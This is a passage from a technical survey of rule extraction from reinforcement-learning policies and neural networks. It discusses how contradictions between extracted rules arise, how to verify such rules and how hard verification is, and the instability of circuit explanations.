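Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, label each situation with a set of actions instead of a single one. The set contains every action whose probability is at least a fraction τ of the highest:

L(s) = {a : π(a | s) ≥ τ · maxₐ′ π(a′ | s)}.

They used τ = 0.9. At the mouse's divided junctions, the threshold would be 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468, so both "left" and "up" would be in the set. Their version of CN2 counts a rule as correct if its action is in the set. Each finished rule still names only one action, and the rules form an ordered list.

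A 20 × 20 grid with a goal in the top-right square shows the benefit. From most squares, going up and going right are equally good. Ordinary CN2 was given only one of the two, chosen at random, and produced a patchwork of rules. The new version produced only two: go up in the rightmost column, and go right everywhere else. These rules did not account for a muddy area in the middle, so a second stage had to correct them.

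The main experiment used an agent trained on a level of a Mario game, where it had to collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and described each situation by the objects in the squares around Mario. They allowed at most five conditions per rule and required each rule to cover at least 20 records. The result was a list of ten rules. Seven, including the final default, make Mario jump, and the other three move him right.

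The ten rules scored badly without refinement, because Mario has to move right to finish the level. In the second stage, the researchers ran the network again, collected the situations where a rule's action differed from the network's, and used them to split that rule into more detailed ones. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules scored about as well as the network.

Even the short list contains hidden overlaps. One rule moves Mario right if one square contains a brick and another contains a red coin. A later rule makes him jump if a third square contains a brick. A single scene could match both rules, but the order of the rules prevents a contradiction.

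Treating near-equal actions as interchangeable is right for the grid, where both routes lead to the same goal, but for the mouse it would hide the choice between the cheese and the corner. The probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so the sets of actions are worth keeping even when the finished rules don't show them. The meaning of the probabilities also depends on the training algorithm. Coppens and colleagues chose one that estimates how likely each action is to be the best, which not all algorithms do.

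### Reporting where rules and agent disagree

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) reports how often the agent disobeys each rule extracted from its policy. The agents had to cross a 5 × 5 grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The researchers trained agents from three random starting points, ran each in 500 test grids, and described every situation by the contents of six squares in front of the agent. One set of rules predicted whether the agent would turn or go forward, and another predicted whether it would turn right or left.

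The agents reached the goal in 97% of episodes. They turned 99% of the time when lava was directly ahead, as the rule predicted, but only 58% of the time when a wall was directly ahead. Otherwise, they tried to walk into the wall.

This summary shows no contradiction because it lists rules for turning but none for going forward. The 42% disagreement still justifies a closer look, though it could have several causes besides a divided policy. The researchers pooled the records of all three agents, so the disagreement may come from one agent behaving differently from the others. Agents also sometimes got stuck until time ran out, and a single agent stuck against a wall could add many nearly identical records. Separate figures for each agent and a count of distinct situations would help rule out both causes.

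### Learned and hand-written agents in Wumpus World

In Wumpus World, an agent has to find gold in a cave and leave without falling into a pit or meeting a monster, the Wumpus. It senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) compared one agent that follows hand-written logical rules with three neural agents. They fitted a decision tree to each agent's behaviour and turned the branches into rules.

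| Agent | Games won | Extracted rules | Rules matching the hand-written agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 50.75% | 9 | – |
| Basic neural | 31.54% | 12 | 4 |
| Neural, rewarded more for exploring | 38.03% | 12 | 5 |
| Neural, with memory | 45.22% | 13 | 7 |

The better neural agents had more matching rules, but the comparison was loose. Two rules matched if they shared at least 60% of their combined conditions, whatever their actions. For example, one of the hand-written agent's extracted rules is to turn if it is at the entrance without the gold, feels no breeze and has not hit a wall. The exploring agent has a rule to move forward if it is at the entrance without the gold and feels no breeze. These rules share three of four conditions, so they count as a match even though their actions are incompatible.

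All four trees predicted their agent's action only about 70% of the time, including the tree for the hand-written agent. That agent follows a fixed chain of rules, but it also remembers where it has been and what it sensed there, while the tree was given only the agent's current observations. Missing information can therefore explain a large share of the choices a tree fails to predict, even when the agent has no internal conflict.

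The published rules for the neural agent with memory contain a contradiction. Under one rule, the agent turns when it senses no breeze or stench, sees no glitter and has no gold. Under another, it moves forward when the same conditions hold and it has just hit a wall. Two branches of a decision tree cannot overlap, so the mistake must have entered after the tree was fitted, perhaps when somebody copied out the rules. This contradiction can therefore be dismissed as evidence of conflicting goals.

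### Adding memory

A *recurrent* network has a memory, called its *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers it carries from one time step to the next. This lets it act differently in two situations that look the same. Suppose the mouse goes left at a junction if it saw cheese there earlier and up if it did not. Rules based only on the current picture would contradict each other, but adding the memory as a condition would resolve the contradiction.

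A *finite-state controller* chooses actions using a limited number of memory states. In each state, the current observation determines the action and the next memory state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way to extract one, based on *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). A small extra network compresses the policy's hidden state into a few values, each restricted to −1, 0 or 1. Eight such values allow at most 3⁸ = 6,561 memory states, and the agent may use far fewer.

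*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two methods that learn controllers from recorded observations and actions. These controllers can assign probabilities to several actions, so they can represent a mouse that may still choose either "left" or "up" after its memory is taken into account.

Researchers often merge memory states to make a controller smaller. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) warn in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging can combine states with different meanings. For example, it could turn "heading for the cheese" and "heading for the corner" into one state if both lead to the same moves in all the recorded mazes. They recommend starting from the full controller and simplifying it in ways that preserve the main decision points.

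### Agents with readable choices built in

Another approach is to build an agent whose main choices are readable from the start. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, NEXUS, which trains a separate neural network with its own reward for each of several skills. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. Readable rules determine which skill to use. The researchers had a language model draft these rules and corrected them by hand, so the rules were not extracted from a trained policy.

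One version of NEXUS allows only one rule to apply at a time. In another, the rules can permit several skills at once, and a learned function chooses the one with the highest expected game reward. In Seaquest, this function chose to rescue divers in about 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, and to surface in about 70%. When the researchers replaced the learned choice with a random one, the game score fell. The learned choice evidently depended on details missing from the rules, such as how close a diver was.

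The skills have different goals, but the function that chooses between them has a single objective, the game score. This makes NEXUS a promising test case for extraction methods. A researcher could extract rules from its behaviour alone and check whether the contradictions occur where two known skills compete.

### Choosing a format for finding conflict

The best way to look for conflict is to mine rules separately for each action and leave them unordered, with no default rule and no voting. The labels should be sets of actions, with a lower threshold than the one in the Mario study. With τ = 0.5, a situation with action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would count as an example for both actions. This combination is a suggestion that would need testing on agents whose goals are known.

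Fitting a decision tree to the same records also helps. Leaves that contain a mixture of actions show where the features fail to predict the agent's choice, either because the agent's behavior is really split or because the features omit a condition.

Later tests will need more than the rules. For every recorded step, the researcher should save:

- the full observation as well as the features computed from it
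- the probability of every action, and the action taken
- the hidden state, if the network has one
- the agent, episode and time step
- enough information to restore the environment to that exact point
- every rule whose conditions hold, including any that an ordering would override

With these records, a researcher can rerun the same network in any situation where two rules contradict each other, changing one detail at a time.

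## What a contradiction says about the network itself

An expert system consists of its rules, so a contradiction between them is part of the system. Rules extracted from a neural network only describe the network, and they may be wrong. For the simplest kind of network, one can prove that if two extracted rules contradict each other, at least one of them is false.

### One input, one output

A *feedforward* network passes its input through a series of layers and has no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. The network is therefore a function N, and N(x) is its output on the input x. A rule φ ⇒ ψ consists of a condition φ on the input and a condition ψ on the output. It is exactly true of the network if N(x) satisfies ψ for every x that satisfies φ.

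Suppose two rules for the mouse are φ₁ ⇒ "left" and φ₂ ⇒ "up", and some input x* satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂. If both rules were exactly true, N(x*) would have to be both "left" and "up". The network gives only one move, so at least one rule is false. Running the network on x* shows which rules fail there. If the mouse goes left, the "up" rule is false, although the "left" rule may still fail on other inputs. If the mouse goes down, both are false.

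The proof needs only one input in the overlap. A *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can find such an input if one exists. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* proves that two rules overlap if and only if their conditions and the background constraints can all hold together, so one call to the solver is enough for each pair. Rules about what an agent avoids must also be checked in larger groups. For example, if four rules each forbid one of the mouse's four moves, any two of them are compatible, but all four together leave it no move.

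The same study looked for conflicts between rules generated by Anchor, a program that explains each prediction with a rule meant to be sufficient for it. The researchers trained several kinds of model on three datasets, generated rules for all the validation cases, and counted the pairs of rules that overlapped but predicted different answers. The percentages are shares of all pairs with different predictions.

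| What the model predicts | Conflicting pairs, neural network | Share, neural network | Share, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a released prisoner reoffends | 150 | 0.52% | 7.81% |
| Whether a loan turns bad | 66 | 1.07% | 9.38% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 3,212 | 3.61% | 7.86% |

Each network gives one answer per case, so at least one rule in each of its conflicting pairs must be false. But these conflicts are weak evidence that the network has conflicting goals. Logistic regression cannot have two goals, since it only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, yet its rules conflicted more often than the network's on all three datasets.

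*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports that most rules in this kind of output fail somewhere in the full range of inputs. This is unsurprising, because the programs fit each rule to inputs near a single case. However, *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that some of the counterexamples are inputs that background knowledge rules out. For the mouse, the full range of inputs includes pictures that don't show a maze. A contradiction that arises only for such pictures is still an error in the rules, but it isn't evidence of how the agent behaves, so x* should be a situation that the agent could meet.

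### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm turns these ideas into two definitions. A set of rules is *consistent* if some network obeys all of them, and contradictory otherwise. It is *exhaustive* if, for every input, the rules allow at most one output. Wurm illustrates them with rules for a network that has one number as input and one as output:

| Rules | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|
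| If x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0. If x ≥ 0, then N(x) = 0. | yes | yes |
| If x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0. | yes | no |
| If x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0. If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then N(x) = 1. | no | no |
| If x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0. If x ≥ −1, then N(x) = 1. | no | yes |

The rules in the third row require N(0) to be both 0 and 1, so no network can obey them. They also allow any value for N(2), so they are not exhaustive. The rules in the fourth row permit at most one output for each input, and none for inputs between −1 and 0.

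Consistency in this sense depends only on the rules. It requires that *some* network obeys them all, not necessarily the one they came from, so every rule in a consistent set could be false of the mouse.

Wurm mostly considers *ReLU networks*, whose neurons output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. The output of such a network never jumps when the input changes slightly, so some rules contradict each other even though they never apply to the same input. For example, no ReLU network obeys both "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) = 0" and "if x > 0, then N(x) = 1", because its output would have to jump at zero. This complication disappears for an agent that takes its top-scoring action, because its choice can switch abruptly from "left" to "up" even though the scores change gradually.

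### How hard the checks are

A program tests a rule against a ReLU network by searching for a counterexample. Each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. Once the program fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear, and the program can search for a counterexample quickly by solving a set of linear inequalities. The full search can still be slow because k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, or about 4.3 billion for 32 neurons.

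Wurm proves that checking whether a set of rules holds for a ReLU network is *co-NP-complete*. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence that a rule fails is the on/off pattern of the neurons at a counterexample and a list of the conditions that hold there. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and at least as hard as any other problem in it. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of ReLU networks, had already reported a matching result for simple properties.

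The result covers rules that give ranges for single inputs, rules with slanted boundaries, and rules that apply when at least M of N conditions hold. It also covers *monotonicity rules*, such as the rule that the mouse will still choose "left" if the cheese moves further left.

Checking whether rules are consistent doesn't involve a particular network, but Wurm shows that it is *co-NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, for all of these types except monotonicity rules. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of rules. One rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and the others require it to be 1 wherever the formula is true and 0 wherever it is false. These rules are consistent exactly when the formula can never be true, so a fast consistency check would also quickly determine whether a formula can ever be true. Monotonicity rules are always consistent because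 a network with the same output for every input obeys all of them.

These are worst cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. Wurm's conditions may combine "and", "or" and "not" in any way. If each rule is instead a list of ranges joined by "and", with no background constraints, two rules overlap whenever their ranges overlap for every feature. A computer can check this almost instantly.

Checks against small networks are also practical. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) tested 780 robot controllers with 32 hidden neurons each. Questions about a single step usually took seconds to answer, while questions about twelve consecutive steps usually took hours. The 12-hour time limit ran out on 9.6% of all questions.

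### Whether rules can capture a whole policy

Another of Wurm's theorems seems to severely limit rule extraction. If a finite set of rules is consistent and exhaustive, and contains only range rules, slanted rules and M-of-N rules, then any ReLU network that satisfies the set must give the same output for every input.

The proof assumes that the network's output is not constant. The output then rises or falls steadily somewhere, and that region contains a small box where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Wurm alters the network inside the box so that each point gets the output that another point in the box had before. The rules still hold, because any rule that applies in the box already allowed all of those outputs. The altered network computes a different function, so the rules did not determine the original one.

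This argument applies only if the network's output varies smoothly with its input, as a steering angle does. Similar reasoning would apply to action probabilities, which also vary smoothly. The argument does not apply to a policy that reports only its top-scoring action, because that action stays the same across whole regions of the input space.

A small example confirms that the theorem itself fails for such policies. Let the score for "left" be max(0, −x) and the score for "up" be max(0, x). The policy then follows three rules: "left" if x is negative, "up" if x is positive, and a tie if x is zero. This set of rules is finite, consistent and exhaustive, but the policy is not constant.

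*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) implies that every ReLU policy of this kind has a finite set of exact rules. Each on/off pattern of the neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of inputs, within which the scores are linear. The inputs in that region for which a given action scores highest form a smaller flat-sided region, which a list of linear conditions can describe. The rules are finite in number because the patterns are. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂ always picks the first class if x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

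For a network of realistic size, the full set would usually be far too large to compute. But its existence shows that any mouse with two goals has an exact description without contradictions, as long as it has no memory and always takes its top-scoring move. The mouse that heads for nearby cheese and otherwise for the corner is just one example.

### Earlier checks of extracted rules

Wurm wrongly states that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before. Thrun proved rules against the network itself in the 1994 paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. To prove a rule, Thrun's method assumes that some input meets the rule's conditions but leads to a different conclusion. It gives each neuron a range of possible values and narrows these ranges by working forwards and backwards through the layers. If the ranges are incompatible, no such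 input exists and the rule is true. The method never proves a false rule, though it may fail to prove a true one.

Thrun applied this method to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, where some positions would drive the arm into a table. One proven rule is that a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. That rule alone covers 17.1% of all positions. Gopinath and colleagues also proved extracted rules, using the Reluplex program.

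Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, came closer to Wurm's question about consistency. They extracted rules from networks that classified credit applicants and turned them into decision tables. A decision table lists the combinations of conditions with the conclusion for each, which exposes conflicts and gaps as the ONCOCIN checker did. This method compares the rules with each other but not with the network, so a table with no conflicts or gaps can still misdescribe how the network treats applicants.

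What does appear to be new in Wurm's paper is the analysis of how hard these checks are, especially for whole sets of rules.

### When conflicting rules can both be right

The one-output argument applies to exact rules about the final output of a network without memory or randomness. In other cases, two conflicting rules can both be accurate, and their conflict may be informative.

Rules about parts of the network are the most relevant to competing goals. Suppose one group of neurons adds 3.1 to the score for "left" when the cheese is to the left, and another adds 3.0 to the score for "up" when the corner is above. Both rules can be exactly true at once, because the network adds up the scores before choosing. The mouse goes left, but its move doesn't show how close the decision was.

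Some rules about neurons are of a different kind. Gopinath and colleagues extract rules such as "if this neuron is on and that one is off, the network picks class 1", and *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers rules from neuron activity and can try to prove them. These rules have internal conditions, but their conclusion is still the final output, so two exact rules of this form cannot conflict on the same input.

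Parts of a system that push in opposite directions may still serve a single purpose. Boomer, a program that learns classification rules, is designed to combine many rules that disagree and add up their contributions. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, 99% of its pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, but the combined classifiers were about 95% accurate on test data. Opposing contributions to a mouse's scores could likewise just be how its network weighs evidence about where the cheese is.

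Rules can also conflict because they omit the agent's memory, although the one-output argument still holds for rules whose conditions include the hidden state. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. The picture is then the same as before, but the hidden state has changed, so the agent can take a different step.

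If a policy chooses at random, as the mouse does at its divided junctions, "left" and "up" can both be right on different visits. Stating the rules as probabilities removes this ambiguity, because the network gives one set of probabilities for each input. "Left has a probability of at least 0.5" and "up has a probability of at least 0.4" can both be true, but if both minimums were 0.6, the total would exceed 1 and at least one rule would be false.

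People often use a general rule together with its exceptions. "The mouse heads for the corner" may be a good summary of the mouse's usual behaviour, even if it turns aside for cheese within five steps. As an exact rule, the summary is false and contradicts the rule about cheese. But it is correct as a default rule, like those in ONCOCIN, and the contradiction then shows that the mouse gives nearby cheese priority over the corner.

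### What the other anomalies mean for a policy

Redundancy in extracted rules may mean that the network has duplicate mechanisms. Suppose one rule sends the mouse forward when something yellow is ahead, and another does so when a wedge shape is ahead. If only cheese is yellow or wedge-shaped in these mazes, either rule is redundant given the other. The network may have separate detectors for colour and shape, or the extractor may have described one detector twice. If there are two detectors, suppressing one may not change the mouse's behaviour, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the suppressed detector plays no part.

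The choice of extractor also affects how much redundancy appears. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* compared decision trees from a standard program, which adds one test at a time, with trees from a program that searches for the best tree overall. Some conditions in the trees were unnecessary because other branches covered the same cases. Among trees with at least one such condition, these made up 33% of all conditions with the standard program and 10% with the other.

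*Circularity* cannot arise among rules that go straight from an observation to an action, because no rule's conclusion is a condition of another rule. A loop can arise if the rules use intermediate concepts, such as "the mouse is searching for cheese", or if the researcher adds a model of how each action changes the next observation. In the second case, the loop may appear as the agent going back and forth.

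Amir and colleagues found many loops of this kind. Their robot had seven distance sensors spaced 30° apart and turned 30° at a time, so after a turn most of the old readings simply moved along by one sensor. This let the researchers link two consecutive decisions and ask whether the robot could turn one way, turn back, and face exactly the same readings again. The controllers had no memory or randomness, so they would then repeat the two turns forever. All of them had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes, yet the check found such a loop in 619 of the 780:

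| Training algorithm | Controllers with a left-right loop (of 260) |
|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 |
| Reinforce | 145 |
| PPO | 214 |

"Turn left" and "turn right" apply to different readings, so the rules don't contradict each other. The loop isn't good evidence of two goals either, because the reward was for approaching and reaching a single target without colliding, and in one example an extra obstacle to the robot's left broke the loop. But a mouse with two goals could get stuck in the same way if each step towards one goal made it favour the other, so a loop is a good place to run further tests.

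Some loops are useful. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that their Sokoban agent walks in circles mostly to give its network more time to plan. When they let the network process the first picture for six extra steps before moving, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced each loop with an equal number of extra processing steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

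A gap in extracted rules means only that the description is incomplete, because the network always produces an output. Such gaps can be large. For Thrun's robot arm, about 11 proven rules covered half of all positions, but 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The rules became narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Thrun notes that no finite number of them would cover everything, because each rule was a set of ranges and the boundary was curved.

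The same thing could happen in an agent with two goals, where its choice switches from one goal to the other. An extractor that keeps only proven rules will never report a contradiction there, but it may leave a gap in its rules. Anyone using such an extractor to look for competing goals should therefore run the agent in the situations the rules don't cover.

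## Finding contradictions created by the extraction

Exact rules about a network without memory or randomness cannot conflict, but extraction programs usually keep any rule that is right often enough, for example nine times out of ten. Two such rules can contradict each other in many situations even when the agent's behaviour is entirely consistent, so the first step is to check whether the extraction created the contradiction.

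### How far two accurate rules can overlap

Suppose two rules give incompatible actions. The first applies in n₁ recorded situations and has accuracy a₁, so it is wrong in n₁(1 − a₁) of them. The second applies in n₂ situations and has accuracy a₂. Both apply in m situations. The agent takes only one action at a time, so at least one rule is wrong in each of those m situations. The overlap therefore cannot exceed the two rules' errors added together:

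m ≤ n₁(1 − a₁) + n₂(1 − a₂).

If both rules cover 1,000 situations and are 90% accurate, each is wrong in 100 situations. They can then overlap in up to 200 situations with no conflict in the policy. The overlap reaches this limit when it contains every error and the rules are never both wrong at once. The limit is 100 situations at 95% accuracy and 20 at 99%.

The limit is lower if one rule is an exception to the other, meaning that the general rule applies wherever the specific one does. The general rule is then wrong wherever the specific rule is right. If the general rule covers 1,000 situations and is wrong in 100 of them, an exception that is 90% accurate can cover at most 111 situations.

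The bound holds for any agent because it depends only on the number of errors. A large overlap therefore can't prove that a policy is in conflict. If the overlap is larger than the bound allows, either the counting is wrong or the accuracy and the overlap come from different records.

Mixing records in this way is an easy mistake. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program, Anchor, designed to keep only rules that are at least 95% accurate, but it estimates their accuracy on altered copies of the case it is explaining. On separate test data, the rules for a network that predicted reoffending were only 93.4% accurate on average. For two rules covering 1,000 cases each, using 93.4% instead of 95% raises the limit from 100 to 132.

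Ribeiro and colleagues thought conflicts between Anchor's rules were unlikely, partly because of the high threshold, but later researchers found thousands. Ribeiro's group had recommended investigating any conflicts that occurred and perhaps raising the threshold. Raising it reduces the overlap between rules, but can also hide part of the agent's behaviour.

### An agent that walks to the nearer target

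Consider an agent that walks to the cheese or to the corner, whichever is nearer, and chooses the cheese if they are equally near. The two always lie in different directions, and each is between 1 and 10 steps away, which makes 100 cases. An extractor that looks at one distance at a time might produce these rules:

- If the cheese is within 4 steps, the agent goes to the cheese.
- If the corner is within 4 steps, the agent goes to the corner.

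The cheese rule applies in 40 cases, because there are four possible distances to the cheese and ten to the corner. It is wrong when the corner is nearer, which happens in 0, 1, 2 and 3 cases when the cheese is 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps away, respectively, for a total of 6 errors. The corner rule also applies in 40 cases, but it is wrong when the cheese is nearer or the distances are equal, so it has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 errors.

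Both rules apply in 4 × 4 = 16 cases, which are exactly the 6 errors of one rule and the 10 errors of the other, so the contradiction consists entirely of the two rules' exceptions.

The table shows what happens to the contradiction under stricter thresholds and with better conditions. It lists the widest rules of this form that meet each threshold.

| Rules | Cheese rule right | Corner rule right | Overlap |
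|---|---|---|---|
| Each target within 4 steps | 34 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 16 |
| 90% threshold: cheese within 3, corner within 1 | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 |
| 95% threshold: cheese within 2, no corner rule | 19 of 20 | – | 0 |
| Cheese no farther than the corner; corner nearer than the cheese | 55 of 55 | 45 of 45 | 0 |

At 95% the contradiction disappears only because no corner rule is accurate enough to keep. The agent still walks to the corner in 45 of the 100 cases, but none of the remaining rules describe this behavior.

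A better remedy is to add the missing condition. In the three contradictory cases that remain at 90%, the corner is one step away and the cheese is one, two or three steps away. Adding "and the cheese is no farther than the corner" to the cheese rule resolves two of them. In the third, both targets are one step away, so both rules still apply. Adding the opposite condition, "and the corner is nearer than the cheese", to the corner rule resolves that case too. The two comparisons then describe all 100 cases without the limits of 3 steps and 1 step. The extractor already had both distances, but its rule format did not allow comparisons between them.

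A single reward is enough to explain this agent. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for reaching either the cheese or the corner, the episode ends there, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Cheese c steps away is then worth γᶜ, and a corner k steps away is worth γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a target three steps away is worth 0.729 and one four steps away is worth 0.656. The nearer target is always worth more, and in a tie the agent loses nothing by choosing the cheese. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore produce the contradictory rules.

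### Seven causes of false contradictions

Inexact rules are one of several ways in which extraction can create a contradiction.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept at less than full accuracy | Most of the rules' errors lie in the overlap | Add conditions until the rules are nearly exact |
| Coarse number ranges | The action changes at a particular value inside a range | Split the range at that value |
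| Omitted features | Situations that look the same in the rules' terms lead to different actions | Try to predict the action from the full observation and the memory |
| Overlap that the agent never visits | No recorded situation meets both rules' conditions | Build such a situation and run the network, or show that none can exist |
| Near-ties between actions | The top two actions have almost equal probabilities | Follow both actions and compare where they lead |
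| Sampling noise | A rule rests on few records | Check the rule on new episodes |
| Unstable extraction | The contradiction appears in some runs only | Repeat the extraction on the same network with other seeds and settings |

*Coarse ranges* can produce contradictory rules when the agent changes its behaviour in the middle of one. The earlier mouse heads for the cheese if it is within 5 steps and for the corner otherwise. Suppose the cheese appears equally often at every distance from 1 to 20 steps. If the extractor can only divide distances after 3 and after 6, it may report "within 6 steps, cheese" (83% accurate) and "4 or more steps, corner" (88%). These rules contradict each other at distances 4, 5 and 6. Running the network at each distance shows that the mouse switches after 5.

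*Omitted features* probably affected the lava agents that McCarthy and colleagues studied. The agents saw the whole grid, but the rules mentioned only six squares in front of them. According to one rule, an agent that turns will turn right if there is lava ahead and the squares to its left and front right are empty. The rule was correct only 69% of the time. The best direction would often depend on where the goal was, and the rule couldn't mention a goal outside those six squares.

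For a network without memory or randomness, some missing condition always exists, so the test is useful only if it finds a fairly simple one that also works on new episodes. Even then, consistent rules don't rule out a second goal, as the mouse with the 5-step limit shows.

Recognizing *unvisited overlaps* requires some knowledge of what can happen in the environment. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* generated constraints automatically, for example that a length cannot be both 17 and more than 30. Such constraints exclude only arithmetical impossibilities, not, say, a maze that the game never generates. The same study found that overlaps are very common among learned rules. In rule sets that the popular toolkit Orange learned directly from data, with no agent involved, about half of all pairs with different predictions overlapped.

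*Near-ties* can make the recorded action arbitrary. Even exact ties are common in some number formats, although Wurm considers them very unlikely in practice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found frequent ties in language models that ran with 16-bit numbers. Changing the batch size also shifted the gap between two answers' scores for the same inputs, by up to 0.125 to 0.5 depending on the model. Rounding alone can therefore make a network choose different actions for the same input. It makes sense to measure this shift first and treat any smaller gap as a tie.

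A very long rule is another sign of a near-tie. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that predicted a man would earn over $50,000, with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his details reversed the prediction, so the Anchor rule explaining it needed nine conditions.

Following both actions shows whether a near-tie between them matters. The near-tie is harmless if both actions lead to the same goal, as on the open grid that Coppens and colleagues used, but it matters if they lead to different places, as at the mouse's divided junctions.

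*Sampling noise* is worst for rules with low coverage. If a rule is right in 9 of 10 independent records, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it is right in 900 of 1,000, the range is about 88% to 92%.

Searching through many candidate rules makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent goes left or up at random, with equal probability. A meaningless condition that covers 10 records has about a 1.1% chance of predicting "left" with at least 90% accuracy. Among 1,000 such conditions, about 11 will reach that accuracy for "left" by chance, and about 11 others will reach it for "up". If each condition covers 20 records, the expected number falls to 0.2 for each action.

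A suspiciously narrow range in a rule is a typical sign that the extraction created the contradiction. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) reports a contradictory rule about credit applications that required the amount to be between 1,804 and 1,843 and covered only 2% of the examples.

### Repeating the extraction

Researchers recognised early on that rule extraction can be unstable. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, proposed four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, explains that rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify test examples in the same way. This differs from logical consistency, because two rule bases can each be free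 of contradictions and still disagree with each other.

The phrase "different training sessions" could include retraining the network, but two networks may really behave differently. To test the extraction, the researcher has to keep the network fixed and repeat only the recording and fitting. Comparing the actions that the rule bases give in a fixed set of situations is also better than comparing their wording, because differently worded rules can describe the same behaviour.

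Rules can agree between runs and still describe the network wrongly. Zhou points out that an extractor may "correct" a network's mistakes, as the edits to Garrido-Merchán's rules may have done. An extractor that left out the mouse's odd trips to the corner in every run would produce stable but misleading rules.

The choice of what to vary also matters. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested the stability of a different kind of explanation, the *circuit*. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. Mahale studied the language model GPT-2 small on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a standard claim about the circuit's size and the layers where it mostly lies.

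Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Fixing the random seed, which selected the example sentences, lowered the disagreement to 73.1%. Fixing the measure used to evaluate the circuits lowered it to 59.4%. Repeating the analysis with only new seeds would have missed most of the instability.

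In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) likewise found that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting how stable the results are.

### Several explanations for one network

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations of each one. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

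They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. To count as a perfect fit, changing a value in the algorithm had to have the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network.

In further experiments with networks of various sizes, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

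Contradictions created by the extraction are easier to detect in rules about an agent's actions than in explanations of its internal workings. Two exact rule bases that cover every situation must give the same actions, however different they look. If the rule bases are inexact and disagree about a situation, running the network in that situation shows which one is wrong. Explanations of the network's internal workings, however, may all pass the available tests and still be incompatible. If one analysis finds a part that tracks the cheese and another finds a part that tracks the corner, both findings may describe the same computation.

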